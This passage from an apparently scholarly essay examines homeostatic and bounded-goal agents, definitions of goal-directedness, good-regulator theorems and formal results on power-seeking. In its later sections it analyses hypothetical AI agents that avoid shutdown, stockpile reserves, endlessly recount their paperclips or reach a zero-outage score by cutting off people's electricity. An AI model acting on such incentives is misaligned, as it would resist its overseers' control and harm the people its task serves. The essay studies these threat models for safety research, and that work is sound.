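where wᵢ is the weight of objective *i*. Suppose food and water both have a target of 10 and a weight of 1. If food is at 10 and water is at 4, the reward is −36. If both are at 7, the total amount is the same but the reward is −18, so the agent prefers to share its efforts between them. Extra food can't make up for missing water, because raising food to 16 while water stays at 4 lowers the reward to −72.

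Pihlakas's formula penalises the size of the deviation, measured as a weighted sum of squares, while Keramati and Gutkin rewarded its reduction. Their equivalence result implies that the two rewards favour the same behaviour over an endless path if the drive is this weighted sum and the agent discounts the future. Under the weighted sum, a thirsty agent values a meal exactly as much as one that isn't thirsty, whereas Keramati and Gutkin's exponents let thirst affect the meal's value.

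Some objectives have no natural target. A business, for example, usually prefers more money to less. For such objectives, Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns, so that each gain is worth less than the last and the agent turns to something else. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) describes many safety objectives as soft constraints. The agent can accept a small violation for better performance, but a large violation should outweigh almost any gain.

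He expects an agent built this way to stop working once it has reached its targets, and to accept correction more readily than a maximizer would, though the claim about correction needs separate examination. One objection is that an agent that stops might still create a helper that keeps optimizing. A more immediate difficulty is that the penalties can grow without limit. Suppose an objective has an unreachable target of 100 and is stuck at 50. Raising it to 51 reduces the squared error from 2,500 to 2,401, a gain of 99, so the agent would accept moving another objective of equal weight from its target to 9.9 units away. Pihlakas acknowledges that badly chosen targets can damage the other objectives, and his proposal gives designers more numbers to get right.

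### Where standard algorithms fail

Pihlakas also built a set of small environments to test whether agents can learn objectives like these. The eight main environments and a simple warm-up all use a five-by-five grid surrounded by walls. In the warm-up, the agent gets more points the more it eats. In the homeostasis environment, it can sense how full it is and loses points for being too hungry or too full. Other environments add water, gold and silver, danger, food that regrows, or a second agent that needs the same food. Joel Pyykkö co-authored the first four versions of the paper describing the environments, and the latest version dates from November 2025.

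Pihlakas tested three standard learning algorithms: deep Q-networks (DQN), which learn the value of each action, and PPO and A2C, which adjust the policy directly. Each algorithm ran with three types of network, with 100 trials per combination. Each trial had about a million training steps, followed by 100 test episodes of 400 steps. For comparison, Pihlakas used an agent that moved at random and one that followed hand-written rules. The table gives average scores when the layout changed between episodes, with the range across the three network types.

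| Environment | Random | DQN | PPO | A2C | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food without a limit | 0.85 | 19.86 to 19.88 | 4.47 to 9.46 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 19.90 |
| Food homeostasis | −90.75 | −91.56 to −90.68 | −92.35 to −92.28 | −92.33 to −92.29 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink homeostasis | −181.76 | −184.37 to −182.10 | −184.61 to −184.48 | −184.56 to −184.54 | 16.12 |

DQN learned to collect unlimited food almost perfectly and also did well when the grid contained dangerous squares or predators, but with a bounded objective it scored about the same as random movement. A2C couldn't learn even the warm-up in these conditions, so its failure at homeostasis isn't evidence that bounded goals are especially hard for it. Keeping the layout fixed helped DQN a little, but its best score for food homeostasis was still −72.91.

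An agent that maximized the score would avoid both hunger and overeating. The algorithms therefore failed to learn the objective, and the results don't show that maximizing it leads to excess. The hand-written rules show that a much better policy exists, but it is less clear why training didn't find it. Yoshida and Man's agents learned to regulate their energy with PPO, but they had a memory, a simpler environment and a reward based on changes in drive. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

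In the sustainability environment, where food regrows unless the agent eats it too quickly, the random agent scored 9.04 and the hand-written rules scored only 0.64. The random agent took longer to find food, so the food had time to spread over the grid. The hand-written rules were good at meeting the agent's present need, but they used up food it would need later.

Pihlakas also tried GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, which scored 19.95 on unlimited food but −92.75 on food homeostasis. He ran only one trial per environment, and the model is old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. Pihlakas and colleagues later ran longer tests on language models, which belong with the evidence on trained networks. Rare failures can also be hard to see in average scores. In some experiments, DQN did notably well in 95 per cent of trials and badly in the other 5 per cent.

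### The same target pursued by another process

An ultrastable system and a homeostatic learner can behave differently even when they have the same essential variable. Suppose the variable must stay between 0 and 20, and Ashby's system has critical states at 2 and 18. If the system's configuration keeps the variable around 5, the configuration doesn't change. A homeostatic learner with a set point of 10 is rewarded for every step from 5 towards 10, so the reward favours improving behaviour that is already good enough for survival.

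This difference comes partly from using a set point instead of limits, and a designer can remove it. Keramati and Gutkin mention a learning agent, described by Hugues Bersini in 1994, that was punished only when its internal state left a "viability zone". The agent's target was almost exactly Ashby's, but it still learned by reinforcement, so it could learn which actions usually led out of the zone and avoid them while still inside.

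Reinforcement also makes better use of experience than blind change does. A homeostatic learner treats its internal state as part of the situation, so it can learn to go to water when thirsty and to food when hungry, and keep both habits. The homeostat would lose the first habit when it acquired the second.

This takes a lot of training. Yoshida and Man used 25,000 training steps for their simplest environment, a million for the row of five positions and 20 million for a two-dimensional field. Whenever an agent died, the simulation started again, which would not be possible for a machine that learned only after its release.

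Once developers freeze its weights, a homeostatic agent can use only the responses it has learned, like the shard-based warehouse robot. If it flew Ashby's aeroplane with the reversed ailerons and had never met that fault in training, it could keep making the roll worse while its drive rose at every step.

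## Which of these systems counts as goal-directed?

A trained agent might keep an aeroplane level until somebody reverses the ailerons, and then fail. It is unclear whether such an agent ever had the goal of level flight or only a habit that produced it. People disagree about such cases partly because they use "goal-directed" in different senses. Three definitions are precise enough to apply to particular machines. The first depends on whether error guides the behaviour, the second on whether the behaviour would change if its effects changed, and the third on how well a utility function predicts the behaviour.

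### Behaviour guided by error

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gives the oldest definition, which considers only an object's inputs and outputs and ignores how it works inside. Behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to something else in time or space. A torpedo that steers towards its target is purposeful, but a clock is not, because its orderly movement leads to no final condition.

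They conceded that this was vague, and gave a narrower definition of what they called teleological behaviour. If *x* is the present state and *x** is the state interpreted as the goal, the error is

e = x* − x.

Behaviour is teleological if the error controls it through negative feedback. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, since the snake gets no signal from the frog once the strike has begun. Some teleological behaviour is also predictive. A cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be, whereas an amoeba follows a source to its current position.

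A thermostat passes this test if the furnace counts as part of it, because Rosenblueth and colleagues classed an object as passive if it only controls energy that stays outside it. The planner that heats a house by predicting the next twelve hours also passes, and its behaviour counts as predictive. An autopilot passes when it is connected correctly but fails when the ailerons are reversed, because its feedback is then positive, even though nothing inside it has changed. The homeostat passes once it has a stable setting. During a search, the error determines whether a switch moves but not whether the next setting will be better.

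The definition distinguishes all these machines from clocks and pendulums, but not from one another. It also doesn't account for the homeostat's ability to recover from a reversal that would make the autopilot fail.

### Adaptation when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The definition is meant to exclude systems whose behaviour suits a goal by accident. For example, a rock exactly the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water very well, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

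Their example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If somebody changes the ice so that the mouse moves as it chooses only a quarter of the time, the two figures swap. A mouse that has learned about the change should now choose left in order to slip right.

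The formal definition separates the events of a single episode from the mechanisms that produce them. The events are the mouse's choice D, its position X and whether it gets the cheese, U. Each has a mechanism, written D̃, X̃ and Ũ, which specifies how that event depends on the others. D̃ is the mouse's policy, X̃ describes the ice, and Ũ describes where the cheese tends to be. Experimenters change one mechanism while holding the others fixed, and let the mouse learn. D is a decision and U is what it aims at if two conditions hold:

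- D̃ responds to changes in Ũ even when U has no further effects.
- D̃ does not respond to changes in Ũ when D has no effects.

The mouse also responds to changes in the ice, but only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese. If its position no longer affected that, the mouse would stop adjusting, so its position is a means of getting the cheese, not a goal in itself.

Kenton and colleagues considered a thermostat whose heater someone has altered to cool the room. The thermostat does not adapt, so it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, the reinforcement learning process is an agent because retraining in a different environment would produce a different policy, but the finished policy with frozen weights generally isn't. An ordinary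 autopilot does not adapt either, so it must also fail to qualify as an agent.

In an online discussion of *Discovering Agents*, one of the researchers extended this reasoning to evolution. If people had evolved in a different environment, they would have different spinal reflexes, so on this view a reflex results from a decision by evolution. The researcher suggested the term "proper agents" for systems, such as people, that can adapt without further evolution or design.

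The test becomes very permissive if the system includes its creator. A plumber who cut the rock to fit the pipe would have cut a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the rock and the plumber together would pass. The result therefore means little unless we specify what the system includes.

The homeostat looks like a proper agent. When Ashby reversed one of its connections by hand, it changed its settings until they compensated for the reversal. He compared this to a rat that has learned to turn right for food in a maze and then has to turn left. The aeroplane with reversed ailerons is the same kind of case. The homeostat therefore satisfies the informal definition without help from its designer.

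However, the homeostat does not satisfy the formal conditions. Suppose a cable breaks and the ailerons no longer affect the roll. An ideal agent that had learned this would have no reason to change its policy, whatever the plane did. The homeostat would leave its switches alone if the plane stayed level but keep stepping them if the plane stayed tilted past the critical angle, so its settings would respond to the roll even when they had no influence on it. Kenton and colleagues also assume that an agent always finds the best policy and breaks ties in a fixed order, whereas the homeostat keeps the first adequate setting it reaches. It would not change its settings if the ailerons became twice as powerful, as long as the roll stayed below the critical angle.

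These standards are strict enough that many animals would fail them too, since an animal in trouble may keep trying things when nothing it does can help. The homeostat seems to adapt to some changes in the effects of its actions without any information about what those effects are.

Even this verdict depends on treating the switch positions as the homeostat's policy. If they are part of its state instead, its policy is a fixed rule for responding according to the present setting and stepping the switch when the deviation is too large. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) criticise the adaptation test because its answer can depend on whether one draws the same causal model with or without separate mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues' best reply is to look at many repeated episodes, and to treat as a mechanism whatever stays constant within an episode but can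 change between episodes.

Roman Leventov objected in the online discussion that reflective agents can change their policy in response to a single event. This matters for language models because, even if their weights are frozen, a message that the heater now cools the room can change what they do next. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's scale of adaptation by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. For example, a species may evolve thicker fur over many generations, while a person who notices the cold puts on a coat. They place language models at the top because people can teach them things in the prompt. A frozen language model that learns of the change may therefore pass where a frozen autopilot fails.

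A planner needs the same information. Schilt and colleagues built a heating planner with a fixed model of what heating does. If somebody swapped the heater for a cooler, the planner would call for more and more "heat" as the house got colder, just as a thermostat would.

### Prediction by a utility function

MacDermott and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They take from Dennett the idea that it makes sense to attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps to predict its behaviour. The calculation has three steps:

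1. Choose the system's decisions, D, and a utility function, U, that the system might be optimising.
2. For every level of expected utility that some policy can reach, find the most random policy that reaches it. This gives a model of how agents with that goal would behave at every level of competence.
3. Find which of these policies best predicts the actual behaviour, and subtract the accuracy of guessing at random.

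In symbols, the score of a policy π is

MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π′(D | observations) − log(1/k) ) ],

where k is the number of options, the sum runs over the decisions, and the maximum is over the policies π′ from step 2.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting policy also goes towards it 80 per cent of the time, and the average log probability it gives the mouse's choices is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

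By this measure, a thermostat that always turns the heat on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm is as goal-directed as possible, with a score of 0.69 per decision. The score does not depend on whether the system represents its goal. More complex systems can get higher totals because they make more decisions among more options, and each decision can provide evidence of a goal.

When the ailerons are reversed, the ordinary autopilot scores higher than the homeostat, even though it always increases the roll. Suppose an observer records 100 separate movements of the ailerons, each of which either reduces the roll (right) or increases it (wrong). The homeostat makes 10 wrong movements before it reaches a working setting and 90 right ones afterwards, so it scores 0.37 per movement. The autopilot gets all 100 wrong and scores 0.69, the same as if it had got them all right. MacDermott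 and colleagues count a policy that reliably does the opposite of what a utility function favours as just as goal-directed as one that reliably does what it favours, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. They mention that one could give such policies a negative score. The autopilot would then get −0.69, which seems to describe it better, since it is about to crash the plane.

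Before the reversal, the correctly connected autopilot scores 0.69, which gives no indication that it will fail afterwards. MEG describes behaviour only under the conditions of the measurement. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this as its main disadvantage compared with the adaptation test, and suggest measuring MEG under deliberate changes to the environment.

The researchers tested the measure in a simulated 4-by-10 grid, where an agent has to cross from one corner to another without going over a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. When the goal was a single square, the best policy scored 37.8 for the actual reward. When the goal region was four squares long, the score fell to 18.9, because more policies succeed at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence that a system is aiming at it. The researchers then had a neural network search for the utility function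 that best fitted the agent's behaviour, and the scores stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the goal region, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted its behaviour well.

An observer could easily conclude that an ultrastable system seeks a particular value when its search only happened to stop there. Suppose the system's limits are 0 and 20, and it settles into a configuration that holds the variable near 5. The goal "stay near 5" predicts this behavior well, while "stay between 0 and 20" predicts it poorly because many other policies would also achieve that goal.

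*Measuring Goal-Directedness* also proves that if a system's decisions can affect an outcome only through some intermediate variable, the system is at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the outcome. An animal whose feeding affected its survival only through its blood glucose, an essential variable, would score at least as high for glucose as for survival. The score therefore can't show which of the two the animal is pursuing. The adaptation test could in principle, because an experimenter could break the link between glucose and survival and see whether the animal still regulated its glucose.

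MEG depends heavily on which variables the investigator chooses. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score for the goal of producing its own actions, which is the triviality objection again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring a system against its effects on the world. For the same reason, they think scoring a language model against the text it outputs would reveal little.

The table compares the verdicts. An asterisk marks those that follow from a definition but that its proponents did not state.

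| System | Error guides its behaviour | It adapts if its actions have different effects | A utility function predicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes* | No, but yes together with its designers | Yes* |
| Fixed autopilot, correctly connected | Yes* | No, but yes together with its designers* | Yes* |
| Homeostat | Yes, once it has a stable setting* | Yes by the informal definition, no by the formal one* | Partly while it searches, well afterwards* |
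| Planning agent | Yes, if it keeps taking readings* | Yes, if its model includes the change* | Yes, if it plans well* |

Only the adaptation test separates the homeostat from the thermostat. It is also the most relevant test for AI safety, because developers want to know what a system will do in conditions they did not train it for. A system that finds new ways to reach the same result when the old way fails is more useful than a thermostat, but it is also harder to stop if the result is bad.

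### Whose goals they are

All three definitions leave out where the goal came from. The homeostat returns its magnets to the centre, but nothing bad happens to it if they stay at the edge. Ashby chose the 45-degree limit and could have chosen another. Di Paolo objected that the essential variables of such machines come from outside, so their goals are not their own. Tom Froese and John Stewart made the same objection in *Life after Ashby* (2010), contrasting the homeostat with a living cell, which continually produces its own parts. If the cell's nutrients fall too low, this production stops and the cell no longer exists, so its limits follow from its own organisation rather than from a builder's decision.

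The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this self-production autopoiesis. Froese and Stewart thought that the theory of autopoiesis had itself inherited problems from Ashby. Bich and Arnellos reply in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology* that the two theories share some vocabulary but have incompatible foundations. Their reply defends the theory of autopoiesis but doesn't answer the objection to the homeostat.

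A more direct reply is that the objection expects too much of Ashby, because a model of how a system adapts to its limits need not explain where the limits come from. The philosopher Stefano Franchi argued that Ashby's work leads to a picture of living things as passive, "sleeping" machines that act only when disturbed. *For Biological Systems, Maintaining Essential Variables Within Viability Limits Is Not Passive*, a commentary on Franchi's article, points out that a living system must work constantly to stay within its limits. It adds that Ashby built the homeostat to study adaptation, which is related to autonomy but distinct from it.

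Šekrst (2026), in *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*, goes further and treats essential variables as internal norms. Critics of Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow objected that feedback from an external target is not real purpose. Šekrst replies that an ultrastable system starts to reorganise when one of its own variables crosses a threshold, whatever is happening outside, and so regulates itself by its own criteria. Her examples are fungi, whose networks of filaments must maintain their nutrient flow and physical structure to survive.

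The idea of an internal norm fits a fungus better than the homeostat. The relay that closes at 45 degrees is inside the machine, so in one sense the norm is internal, but Ashby put it there and the machine has nothing at stake. Šekrst's definition still covers the homeostat, because she defines norms by what they do and leaves their origin open. Her opponents could answer that the origin determines whether a goal is the system's own. But an animal does not choose its limits either. Natural selection gave it the pain and hunger that make it change its behaviour, so an outside origin cannot be enough to make a goal someone else's. The remaining difference between an animal and the homeostat is that the animal dies if its regulation fails.

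A trained system is closer to the homeostat in this respect. Its developers choose the reward, and its weights survive on a disk whether or not it succeeds at a task. If real goals require something to be at stake for the system itself, today's AI agents may have none. This could matter a great deal to whether an AI system has interests or deserves moral consideration.

Where a system's goal came from matters much less for predicting what the system will do. A torpedo is no less dangerous because its target comes entirely from its makers. A goal that comes from outside the system may also differ from the one its makers intended. In Ashby's machines, the apparent goal depended on where the triggers and sensors were, and in a learned agent it depends on what training did to the weights. The developers of the maze-solving network rewarded it for reaching cheese, but it also tended to go to the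 corner. The objection is still useful, because people who want to change a target that comes from a process such as training have to know whether that process is still running.

### Whether a regulator needs a model

A planner uses a model of the world, but the homeostat appears to work without one. Ashby's best-known theorem seems to rule this out. He and Roger Conant published it in 1970 in "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System."

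In their setting, the system is in some state S, the regulator takes an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. The regulator is good if it makes Z as predictable as possible, which means minimising its entropy,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action when the system is in the same state. They called this function from states to actions, R = h(S), a model.

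The proof relies on the fact that mixing outcomes adds entropy. Suppose the room is in a certain state half the time, and in that state the regulator tosses a coin between an action that leads to 20 degrees and one that leads to 21. In all other states the result is 20 degrees. The outcome is then 20 degrees three-quarters of the time and 21 degrees the rest, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. Always choosing the first action reduces the entropy to zero. If two actions lead to the same outcome, tossing a coin between them complicates the regulator without reducing entropy.

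The theorem proves much less than its title suggests. A thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is cold already counts as a model because it has a rule linking states to actions, even though it needs no memory and makes no predictions. The theorem also assumes, in effect, that the regulator can respond directly to the system's state, whereas a model is most useful when part of the state is hidden. Its standard for good regulation, low entropy, only requires a constant outcome, so a regulator that always kept the room at the same freezing temperature would be perfect.

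John Wentworth proposed a repair to the good regulator theorem in 2021. He considered a regulator that receives information, has to store some of it, and learns only later which of many goals to pursue. To do as well as possible on all of them, it has to store everything in the information that is relevant to the hidden state. This stored information is much closer to what people usually mean by a model, and the regulator needs it because it could be given any of many goals.

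In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Nathaniel Virgo and colleagues showed that whenever a system succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can consistently interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it senses things. But the beliefs belong to the observer's interpretation, and they can be trivial. This explains how simple machines can regulate well with no apparent model. The homeostat would count as having such beliefs while it kept its magnets centred, but this interpretation explains little about how it works.

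Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result about agents that can pursue many goals. If an agent reliably achieves a wide enough range of goals that take several steps, one can recover an approximate model of its environment from its choices alone. Suppose a lever works with some unknown probability. An experimenter has the agent choose between two goals for its next 100 pulls, either that the lever works at most *k* times or that it works more than *k* times. If the agent switches goals when *k* is around 70, it is acting as if the lever works about 70 per cent of the time. The recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent handles longer goals and fails less often. The result does not extend to agents that pursue only one-step goals.

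These results fit the difference between Ashby's machine and a general planner. A system that keeps a few fixed variables within limits may not need anything we would call a model, but one that can achieve many different goals on request must contain much information about what its actions lead to. Language models used as agents belong to the second group to the extent that they succeed at such goals, whatever their developers meant them to learn.

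### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

It is hard to measure how strongly a language model pursues a goal, because a model that fails may be trying and lack the ability. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers dealt with this by comparing a model's performance with what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities. The score is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result possible with its abilities − random result).

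A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, 0 means it did no better than chance, and a negative score means it did worse.

The researchers used a simulated world of blocks, with tasks such as measuring blocks and building towers. They also used simpler tests to measure how well each model could do the parts of a task. If towers built at random average 20 cm, and a model measures and stacks well enough to build one of 40 cm, then a tower of 35 cm scores (35 − 20)/(40 − 20) = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 with a poor tower if it does as well as its measurements allow. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated the model's abilities.

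Most of the Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic models tested fell short of full goal-directedness, and encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference. The models date from early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The method measures how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions. A low score could mean that the model pursues no goal very strongly or that it is pursuing a different one, and those possibilities have very different implications for safety.

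*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines both an agent's behaviour and the model's internal activations. The researchers first tested the agent's basic capabilities, then altered its environment in controlled ways and gave it tasks with several goals, some of them only implied or useful as steps towards others. They also trained probes, which are small models used to read particular information from a network's activations. They used these to test whether information relevant to the goal was present before and after the agent reasoned about its next move.

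The altered environments resemble the adaptation test, since they show whether the agent still reaches its goal when its usual route no longer works. The probes test for an internal description of the goal, which none of the three definitions covers. The homeostat behaves as if it had a goal but contains no such description, and a probe could help show whether a language model contains one. A network can contain information that it doesn't use, so the stronger test is to change the activations and see whether the agent goes somewhere else, as Mini and colleagues did with the maze-solving network.

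*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from internal states. The homeostat partly supports this, because the verdict on it changes when an investigator counts its switches as part of its state. But once the investigator has fixed the system's variables and boundary, it is a matter of fact whether the system recovers from a given change, such as the reversed ailerons, after which the homeostat levels the plane but the autopilot doesn't.

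## Do bounded goals remove the incentive to gain resources and control?

The argument for instrumental convergence is that some means are useful for almost any end. An agent that makes paperclips and one that proves theorems can both achieve more if they have more electricity and nobody destroys them. Steve Omohundro made this argument about AI in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and *Superintelligence* (2014). The argument doesn't require a hostile agent. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computers to prove a famous conjecture.

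*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that an agent may seek power even if it has better ways to reach its goal, because an agent able to do many things can use the less effective means as well. For example, drinking water may be the most important thing people do to stay alive, but they look after their health too. The argument is weaker if the goal is bounded, because once the best means has nearly secured the goal, the others can add little. How much they add depends on the risks that remain and on how far ahead the agent looks.

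### Power as a choice of futures

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the argument into theorems. (This is the Alex Turner who later helped to propose shard theory.) They measured the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there on average, over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V*(s, γ) is the highest expected return the agent can get from state s under reward function R, and the average is over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being at s, and the fraction in front stops the figure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

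Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end gets one such number forever, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can stay where it is or move permanently to one other state gets the larger of two numbers, which averages 2/3. With three states to choose from, the average is 3/4.

The theorems rest on a counting argument. In the video game Pac-Man, suppose the player can end up dead, with a cherry or with an apple, and a reward function gives these outcomes 10, 5 and 0 points in one of six possible orders. Death gets the 10 points in two of the orders and a fruit gets them in four, so staying alive is optimal twice as often. More generally, if the options available after one action include a copy of all those available after another, then under certain conditions the first action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of any reward function.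 Turner and colleagues concluded that, for agents that maximize average reward over unlimited time, most rearrangements favour avoiding a dead end such as destruction or shutdown.

The proofs assume a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, an optimal policy and the right symmetries between options. They also count every rearrangement of a reward function equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledged that developers do not choose reward functions at random. Gaining power is also not always optimal. In one small environment they describe, the action that led to more power (0.75 against 0.67) was optimal for only a third of the reward functions.

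By the same counting, a bounded goal can remove much of the incentive to avoid dead ends, provided that the target is wide and the agent can be certain of the outcome it chooses. Suppose an agent can choose among 100 final outcomes, one of which is a dead end, and its goal is to reach an acceptable one. If only one outcome is acceptable, the agent has a reason to avoid the dead end in 99 of the 100 possible cases. If 90 outcomes are acceptable, the dead end is usually among them, so the agent has a reason to avoid it in only 10 per cent of cases and is indifferent in the rest.

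### Agents that do not optimize

Real agents are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a broader condition called retargetability. Let A be a small set of outcomes and B a larger one. A decision process is retargetable from A to B if, whenever its settings make A more likely than B, rearranging them can make B more likely than A. If every setting that favours A has *n* such rearrangements, and the resulting settings are all different, then at least *n* times as many settings favour B as favour A.

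Many rules meet this condition. A satisficer, for example, picks at random from all the outcomes that score above some threshold. In the Pac-Man example with a threshold of 3, the satisficer always survives when death scores 0. When death scores 5 or 10, one fruit also scores above the threshold, so the satisficer has an even chance of dying. Survival is therefore more likely than death in two of the six orders and equally likely in the other four.

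Averaged over the six orders, the satisficer, the maximizer and a player that picks one of the three outcomes at random all survive two-thirds of the time. The tendency to survive in this example comes from the number of outcomes on each side, so calling it a drive would be misleading.

Ability matters because the agent has to be able to bring about the outcome it picks. As Turner and Tadepalli note, turning a steering wheel at random is very different from driving to a random destination. Their example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, which has a key in the first room and a sword in a later one. An algorithm that explores well enough will stay in the first room if the key is worth more and leave if the sword is worth more, so swapping the two rewards redirects it. The DQN algorithm never learned to leave the first room, so changing the rewards could not redirect it in this game. Turner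 and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, and they speculate that such methods will eventually produce agents that seek power in the real world. This speculation assumes that different rewards would give an agent different internal goals.

An ultrastable system seems retargetable at first, since changing its critical states changes what it appears to seek. Suppose a machine tries three configurations at random. One makes it break down, and the other two make it run in different ways, Y and Z. The critical states allow only one of these three outcomes. If the machine could resume its search after a breakdown, it would always end at the allowed outcome. It would then end up running for two of the three possible targets, just as Pac-Man stays alive in two of his three outcomes.

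But a broken machine can't search. If the target is Y or Z, the machine is as likely to hit the breakdown first as it is to find the target, so it ends up broken half the time. If the target is the breakdown itself, the machine always ends up broken. No target makes the machine more likely to end up running than broken, so it does not meet Turner and Tadepalli's condition. Blind search meets that condition only if the system can survive its trials and its configurations include ways of gaining power. A homeostat whose switches can only change the currents between four magnets has no such configurations.

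### The case for stopping

The case for bounded goals is that an agent has no reason to continue once it has met its targets. Pihlakas's *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025) gives the example of an AI that has to make 100 paperclips. Once it has made them, it stays idle as long as its other objectives are also close to their targets. Having several objectives further restrains the agent, since a huge effort on one would usually pull it away from the others.

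Bostrom had already objected in *Superintelligence* that a reasonable agent is never completely certain it has met a finite target, since it might have miscounted or its sensors might be faulty. Suppose the agent is 99.99 per cent sure that it has made 100 paperclips, and a recount would make it 99.9999 per cent sure. If success has utility 1 and failure has utility 0, the recount is worth about 0.0001. An agent that maximizes expected utility will recount for even this small gain if recounting has no downside. It will then look for a better way to count, because it can always become a little more certain that it has met the target.

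Pihlakas recognises part of the problem, accepting that intermediate objectives, such as accumulating money or building guarantees against future risks, can still be unbounded. He notes that an AI with an excessively strong safety constraint might try to use all the resources in the universe to verify that it was safe. His remedy is again diminishing returns, which help if the agent has something better to do with its effort. If the agent has met all its other targets, a very small gain may still be the best one available.

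A bounded goal also does not specify what happens to anything it leaves out. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is scored partly on the number of outages. An agent can't do better than zero outages, so that part of the objective is bounded. But the agent could reach zero by preventing people from using electricity. Their proof about fixed objectives and catastrophe, discussed earlier, allows ties between outcomes and does not require an objective that can increase forever. They recommend limiting what the agent can do and prove that the right limit makes the outcome useful as well as safe.

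### What a reserve is worth

Suppose a system fails if it leaves its limits, and it has a 1 per cent chance of doing so at each step. Its chance of lasting 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A reserve, such as a spare battery or a store of fuel, would cut the risk to 0.1 per cent per step and raise the chance to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90. The goal is bounded and is the same in both cases. A planner that maximizes its chance of staying within the limits will acquire the reserve as long as any risk in getting it lowers that chance by less than the 0.54 it adds.

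The gain depends strongly on the horizon, the number of steps the planner cares about.

| Horizon (steps) | Chance of success without the reserve | Chance with the reserve | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.990 | 0.086 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.905 | 0.539 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

If getting the reserve lowers the planner's score by 0.1, a planner with a horizon of ten steps will do without it, and one with a horizon of 100 steps will get it. At 10,000 steps this reserve is nearly useless, but the planner then needs a much larger one. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting that long, it would have to cut the risk to about 0.001 per cent per step.

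The penalty for acquiring each reserve determines where the planner stops. Suppose it has a horizon of 100 steps and each additional reserve divides the risk by ten. The second reserve raises the chance of success from 0.905 to 0.990, a gain of 0.085, and the third raises it to 0.999, a gain of 0.009. With a penalty of 0.1 per reserve, the planner acquires one. With a penalty of 0.01, it acquires two. With no penalty, it never stops, like the agent in Bostrom's objection. A bounded goal therefore shrinks the gain from each further reserve but doesn't by itself make the planner stop.

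The incentive to acquire reserves also depends on whether failure is permanent. Suppose the system recovers after one step outside the limits, and its utility is the fraction of time it spends within them. The reserve then raises utility from about 0.99 to 0.999. The gain is 0.009, down from 0.54 when failure was permanent, so if acquiring a reserve lowers utility by 0.1, the planner would no longer acquire even one. Making failures recoverable can therefore reduce the incentive more than widening the target.

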